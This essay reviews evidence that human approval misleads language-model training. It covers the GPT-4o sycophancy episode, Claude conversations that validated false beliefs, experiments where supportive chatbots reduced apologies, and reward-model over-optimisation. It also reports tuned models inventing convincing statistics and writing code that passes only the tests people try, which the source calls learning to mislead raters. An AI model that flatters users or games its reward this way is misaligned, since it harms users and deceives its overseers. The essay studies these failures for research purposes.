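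In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The experts agreed well about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (a kappa of 0.77), but much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Three language models agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, with a median alpha of 0.60 for the models and 0.55 for the experts. Learning from much of the same text could be enough to make models agree, and attending similar courses might have the same effect on people.

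A simple model shows how much shared taste can matter. Assume for the sake of argument that a passage has a real quality. A rating is then the sum of that quality, a taste that everyone in the rater's group shares, and personal noise. If these are independent and have variances $q$, $s$ and $e$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{q+s}{q+s+e}, \qquad \text{validity} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+s+e}}$$

Agreement here is the correlation between two raters, and validity is the correlation between one rater and the real quality. These are invented values:

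| | $q$ | $s$ | $e$ | Agreement | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Lay readers | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In this example, the experts agree with each other three times as well as the lay readers do but are no better at judging quality. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove shared taste, so the average of 20 lay readers would have a validity of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for the average of three experts. Real lay readers also share tastes, such as a liking for length and confident wording, and real experts may well perceive quality better. Agreement figures alone don't show how large either effect is.

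The MFA readers may have similar tastes. In interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, one writer said that many students arrive having read "all the same books", and another compared AI's uniform voice to the uniformity that MFA programmes encourage. A researcher could test this by adding experts from other traditions, such as romance editors or critics trained outside the United States. If the new experts agreed with the MFA readers about the same passages, a common education would be a less likely explanation. Both groups might still share a preference for difficult prose that most readers don't have.

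In fields with checkable answers, a researcher can compare expert and lay ratings with the facts. If physicians agree that a dose is safe, a pharmacology reference can show whether they are right. For the same reason, a high alpha means more for a summary's consistency with an article than for its relevance, since anyone can check consistency against the article. A written standard can raise agreement without providing this kind of check. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87 when they scored legal reasoning against a list of issues. This shows that they applied the list consistently, but the list could still have been incomplete.

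### Whose verdict should count

Most chatbot output is for people who aren't experts in its subject. Under Coyne's proposal, doctors could judge whether a medical answer is correct, and patients could judge whether it is clear. A doctor who finds an explanation too simple may be right that it leaves out something important, but can't judge for patients whether it is readable.

Lay judgement can matter even in law, because courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would think or do, and lawyers may be poor judges of that. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on research that put identical questions to laypeople and to legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the language models tested gave answers closer to the laypeople's. Tuning a model towards the professionals' answers would make it less useful to a lawyer who wants to know how ordinary people understand a situation.

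Judgements of emotional support are harder to divide between experts and lay raters. The person who is upset knows best whether a reply was comforting, but may not notice that it accepted a one-sided account of an argument. A clinician may notice, but knows only what the post says about the argument. Asking users whether the reply was comforting and clinicians whether it accepted a one-sided account would keep these judgements separate, but wouldn't settle which matters more.

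When fiction is meant to entertain general readers, their judgment should count for more than experts'. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred AI. The quiz attracted people interested in the subject, so its respondents aren't a representative sample. Experts' judgment should count for more when a user wants to meet a professional standard. Someone who asks for criticism of a manuscript before sending it to a literary agent wants to know what a trained reader would think, even if their friends would prefer the draft as it is.

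## Whether approval and use track lasting benefit

A chatbot can encourage a writer to send off a manuscript that isn't ready. The writer might give the reply a thumbs-up and come back with the next chapter, so the reply would look like a success by both ratings and use. To find out whether either one tracks lasting benefit, researchers need a separate measure of what happened to the user afterward. Few studies have one, and some of those follow people for less than an hour.

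### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of approval misleading a developer comes from the company's own account rather than an experiment. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

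OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Before the launch, results from the company's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

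Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and none of the formal pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were one of the things it measured. A model tuned to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them, whether or not its advice has improved.

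OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about the sequence of events. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller, more cautious account later that week. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

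A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Someone asks about a poor business plan. The main reward gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the new signals give them 5 and 9. If the new signals have a combined weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{candid} = 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 6 + 3w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ is more than a third. One new signal with a weight of 0.2 leaves the candid reply ahead by 7.4 to 6.6. A second signal like it puts the flattering reply ahead by 7.2 to 6.8, a reversal that a developer would miss by testing each signal separately.

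The obvious test of OpenAI's explanation would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this in its account. Nor does it give any measure of what happened to people who took the model's advice. Users in a test approved of the model, yet the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to act, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

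### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Anthropic has much more systematic data on which kinds of conversation get a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one group of conversations, Claude told people that ordinary coincidences proved they were being stalked. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote every message in a courtship for the user to send.

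The researchers call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did. They had a Claude model rate this potential in each conversation from none to severe. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

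To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in each category with the share across all the rated conversations. They also looked at the smaller number of conversations with signs that harm had already occurred:

| What was at risk | Thumbs-ups where harm was possible | Thumbs-ups where harm had visibly occurred |
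| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Substantially below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Substantially below baseline |

Users tended to disapprove when they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and later regretted sending it, but they tended to approve when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

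This split is partly due to how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised a harmful action by the regret a user expressed ("it wasn't me"), and such a user is likely to press thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs by signs that the user had adopted them, such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a positive rating. Users who regretted an action but never told Claude don't appear in the table's last column. The result for value judgements may also rest on few cases, since the researchers found no visible harm of that kind in the 1.5 million conversations.

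The higher approval for potentially harmful conversations doesn't have this problem, but people choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may differ from other users. The mix of rated conversations can also change. If models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs-down for broken code, and personal conversations will make up more of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one reason disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations during 2025. But they found higher approval for potentially harmful conversations in every subject area, so the difference between personal and technical conversations doesn't explain it.

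Each rating covered a whole conversation, and users didn't see alternative replies. Someone in distress might have given a thumbs-up for Claude's patience, but might have liked a more careful answer just as much. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Thumbs ratings don't necessarily shape a model directly, either. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the preference for such answers that users' thumbs ratings seem to show, but it didn't counteract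 it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In an experiment, unlike in the Claude data, researchers can give similar people different advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, such as a quarrel over household chores. Reddit users had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the Reddit users.

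In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it either to support the person or to disapprove. This table gives the effect of the supportive version, compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Imagined dispute (second experiment) | Own dispute (live chat) |
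| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, users rated the supportive chatbot about half a point higher for quality, but it left them about half a point less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive advice.

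In the second experiment, participants were told that either a person or an AI had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. People rated the same advice 0.64 points higher when they thought it came from a person, but it didn't influence their judgement noticeably less when they thought it came from an AI. A developer couldn't have told from the ratings how strongly the advice had affected people.

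Less willingness to apologise is a bad outcome only if an apology is due. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users' verdict is some evidence that it was, though Reddit users have their own norms. The live chat had no such verdict. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants may have been right to defend themselves and to give that chatbot a low score.

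The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The figures therefore compare support with disapproval, and part of the difference may arise because disapproval made people unusually apologetic. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship improved. Still, a user who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants an outside view, and participants called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

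### Coding assistants and tutors

Researchers can measure outcomes more objectively in programming, because code either passes its tests or doesn't. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one model, either through autocomplete, which suggested code as they typed, or through chat. Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average.

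| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people over a minute per task, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions than the smaller model's and rated it less helpful. More of them complained that its suggestions didn't fit what they were doing. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as GPT-3.5's. People may have been reacting to these irritations, which apparently didn't slow them down much overall.

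Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but the evidence is fairly thin. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so preferences and performance differ only in how they rank the two CodeLlama models. The differences between those two in how often programmers accepted suggestions and copied code could be due to chance, as could CodeLlama-34b's advantage over having no AI. The clearest result is that participants with the chat version of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the smaller chat model, though the true figure could be from 3% to 39%.

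People in the study rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, but they performed fairly similarly with either. No assistant clearly increased the number of tasks people completed, so the benefit was mostly speed.

Acceptance and copying rates agreed with the helpfulness ratings. A company with only those figures would probably have taken the agreement as confirmation and chosen the wrong CodeLlama model. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it. Checking whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds worked better. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the time savings.

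People can misjudge how much time AI saves them, even on work they know well. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistake is more relevant here, because a satisfaction survey would have recorded it as a benefit.

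Education has a similar problem, because help that makes homework easier can leave a student with less practice. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with only their notes and textbook, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. They didn't report having learned less. Students who used a second version of the chatbot, which gave hints that teachers had helped prepare, did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam.

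The ordinary chatbot would have looked harmless or better if judged by students' practice scores or their own impressions. Neither version improved exam results, even though the one with hints raised practice scores much more. The experiment measured what students thought they had learned rather than which chatbot they would choose, so it is less direct evidence about preference ratings than the advice experiments.

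### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media offers the closest direct test comparing behaviour with stated preference, because platforms rank posts by expected engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a baseline not influenced by engagement.

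Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also answered questions about its leaning and how it affected their view of each side.

The algorithm's tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the baseline. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the baseline tweets. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading the algorithm's tweets, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents.

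Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Yet participants in this study did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. On politics, then, people's stated preferences did not match their behaviour. Participants reported more happiness with the engagement ranking, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

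Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the collected tweets that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the person's politics. If people say they don't want to see hostile tweets from the other side, a platform that follows their wishes will remove some disagreement along with some of the hostility. The preference for agreement seen in chatbot ratings may therefore also affect what people say they want when asked directly.

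Nobody used the third timeline, so the study doesn't establish whether people would have spent less time on it or been glad after a month that they had used it. The answers also came from a survey, and people may have wanted to appear more high-minded than they are when scrolling.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a later, longer experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Its rules came from the researchers' idea of a healthy discussion, so it is closer to a written standard than to either kind of preference. Steady enjoyment suggests that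 users gave up little for the improvement, but this measure still relies on their reports of how they felt.

### When users can't see the effect

Ratings seem most useful where people know what they are judging and their behaviour is partly automatic. Someone can linger on an infuriating tweet, or keep eating crisps at a party, and still be right when they say they don't want more.

Behaviour tracks lasting benefit better when it comes after the user has tested the answer. A programmer who keeps code has usually had time to read or run it, whereas one who rates a suggestion straight away may be judging how relevant or quick it seemed. Even a minute's delay made a difference in the RealHumanEval study. But a delay helps only if something reveals a mistake in the meantime, such as code failing a test, and that may never happen with a false belief about one's family.

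Tracking return visits wouldn't have exposed the sycophantic advice, since participants said they were more likely to go back to the supportive chatbot. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with flattery that users tire of or see through, but not when users stay satisfied because they never discover the error, like the Claude users who went on believing what they had been told. Asking for ratings after the outcome instead of right after the conversation has the same limit.

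In those cases, a developer needs evidence other than the user's approval or behaviour. A school can test students without access to AI, and a fact-checker can check a claim that a user accepted. If a user sought advice about a quarrel, a researcher could ask the other person a month later whether things had improved. The chatbot's advice may have discouraged the user from apologising, but the other person never used the chatbot, so their view appears in neither the ratings nor the usage data.

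## What training does to errors in the ratings

A reward model that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still misjudge the answer it scores highest. An answer can get a top score because it is good or because the model overrates it, and training for higher scores favors both kinds of answer.

### Why the top score misleads

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, the chosen answer scores 2.5 points above a typical answer. Half of that gain is quality and half is error, because choosing the highest score favours answers with positive errors as well as better answers.

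Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for the share of the gain that is quality:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

A developer who took the score at face value would expect twice the improvement that users get. But users do get an improvement, and it keeps growing as the model writes more answers. Quality can fall if a few errors are far larger than the rest. Say that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its quality is only average:

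| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The trick is so rare that it would hardly affect a test of the reward model's accuracy. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 answers contains it, and that answer will almost certainly get the highest score. A developer who sees only the score can't tell that quality has started to fall.

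Averaging scores from five people would raise quality's share of the gain from a half to five sixths, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that each rater is right only 40% of the time about some kind of item, such as a confident answer with a subtle mistake. A majority of five is then right about 32% of the time:

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32$$

The majority of 25 raters is right only about 15% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these ratings will reliably score the confident mistake above the correct answer, and tuning will make the language model produce that mistake more often.

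### Over-optimisation, measured

Gao and colleagues studied how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

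The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the drift that the RLHF formula charges for. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon the errors outweigh the gains. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

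More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. A larger language model made little difference to the amount of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, and that the PPO curve fits them too when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and might have made it worse.

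Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and the others had 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that the gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted drift ($d^2$), $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, allowing more drift doesn't raise this ceiling.

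In the experiments, the best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about a quarter. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise that 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's real preference.

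Both experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct, so neither captures mistakes by the raters themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that perfectly reproduced those raters' judgements would have rewarded the same behaviour.

### Flipping labels on purpose

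Besides the experiment in which people defended choices they hadn't made, Wu tested what wrong labels do to a reward model. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's early preference data at random and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
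| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy did. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy test can miss serious damage.

Random flips in the ratings shrink the gaps between scores, and a flip rate of 25% is enough to halve even small gaps. This does less harm than it might seem, because the scores stay in the same order and best-of-n uses only that order. In RLHF, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, so the model drifts less from its starting point.

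Changes in the rankings matter more, but some were improvements. With 10% of the labels flipped, 11% of pairs changed order, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, judged by the dataset's own labels.

Which labels are wrong also seems to matter. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu finds this worrying because people are least sure about close calls. But an unsure rater still gets about half of the close calls right, and Wu reversed all of them. Reversing them all is more like a shared bias, such as always choosing the longer answer when two are close. Oddly, reversing the clearest pairs did less harm, even though those should show most plainly what raters like. Wu doesn't say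 how the gaps were measured.

Wu then had a language model write up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The clean reward model's picks gained 0.335 points on the gold standard, but the gold standard was that same model, so the gain isn't evidence that people would have liked the answers. With half the labels flipped, the gain was about zero, no better than picking at random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, which is unavoidable when the highest-scoring answer is always picked.

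Wu notes that commercial reward models typically have at least 7 billion parameters and might tolerate more errors. The original labels were noisy too, since researchers agreed with only about 63% of them. Wu infers that 10 to 15% of the labels were wrong, but if researchers and raters make mistakes equally often, about 25% were.

Bad labels can go unnoticed outside experiments. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by reading examples by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

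### Answers that became harder to judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They recruited 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each reader saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

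The researchers tuned the reading model in two ways. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Arena votes. The results before and after tuning were:

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
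| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the tuned models' answers between 6 and 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People didn't put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

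The untuned reading model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The tuned programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tried. In one example, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untuned model's program, which had a more obvious bug, passed 58%.

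When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy improved and people were fooled far less often. The problem was therefore mainly the reward. Training reinforced whatever scored highly, whether or not the models had any intention to deceive.

Readers had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, too little time to read them properly, so they had to rely on the argument. They were close to guessing even before tuning. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests instead of using people's ratings. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the verdicts themselves. The language models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

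Later results suggest the harm depends on the reward model and the question. When Anthropic tested one of its own reward models in 2026, picking the highest-scoring replies hardly changed the rate of disempowering replies. Work on sycophancy from the same year tries to explain when such selection makes replies worse.

### From a slight bias to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user holds a false belief. A model can agree with the user or correct them. In theory, the best solution to the RLHF formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every agreeing answer scores $g$ points more than every correction, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

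$$e^{g/\beta}$$

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before tuning, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives $g = 0.2$.

| Charge for drift ($\beta$) | Agreement after tuning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The reward model in this example matches the raters' preferences exactly, so more ratings wouldn't change the result. Because training keeps favouring the side with the higher score, a bias of 55 to 45 produces a model that agrees most of the time. The result also depends on the untuned model. If that model agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises to only about 7% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

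Scores vary both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues show that gentle training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Stronger training gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

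Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing the problem. Say they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair they choose an excellent correction 95% of the time. The average gap is then

$$0.9 \times \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} - 0.1 \times \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx -0.11$$

so gentle training would make the model agree less.

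The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, which public reward models scored. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before PPO.

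The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most of these prompts. The answers were also written on instruction, and a model told to defend a falsehood may write differently from one that does so unprompted.

Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be worst when people rate replies to their own prompts, the arrangement John Schulman asked about. Shapira and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

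### Familiar text and narrower output

A small bias towards familiar wording can grow in the same way. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that raters systematically favour text that seems familiar, and that this is a major reason tuned models give less varied answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the preference remains when the answers are equally correct, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

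Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If raters liked them equally, RLHF would leave these shares alone. Suppose instead that the reward includes a small bonus for familiarity, $t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + t/\beta}$$

If $t$ were 0.1, raters would choose the most common joke over the rarest only 54% of the time. But if $\beta$ were also 0.1, the jokes' shares after tuning would be 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the most common joke's share to 89% and reduce the rarest's to less than 0.5%.

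The evidence on real models is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced the loss of variety to DPO and found that fine-tuning on examples had preserved it. After tuning, all of a model's answers had essentially the same meaning on 40 to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This percentage is a poor measure of lost creativity, since a factual question may have only one right answer.

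Repetitive output also has causes other than ratings. The same paper cites researchers who traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples can leave a model too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Replacing human raters with language models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges also prefer text they find predictable. The paper notes that very improbable text is often defective, so avoiding unfamiliar text is partly sensible. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no further training, in which the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each.

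### Keeping the errors in check

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drift. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting drift, $K$, grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so ten times as many ratings would justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. Limiting drift reduces the effect of shared bias but doesn't reverse it. In the sycophancy example, agreement rose even under the largest penalty.

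During training, developers can also collect fresh ratings of the model's current answers and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same drift into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the gold score under PPO, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Fresh ratings mainly help with errors that raters can see. For example, people would probably mark down a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. On Wen and colleagues' reading questions, fresh ratings could have made things worse, because people accepted more wrong answers after tuning.

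An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to do well with more than one of them. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though in one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, ensembles didn't eliminate it. An ensemble can catch an error that only one model makes, but models that all learned from the same raters are likely to share those raters' biases.

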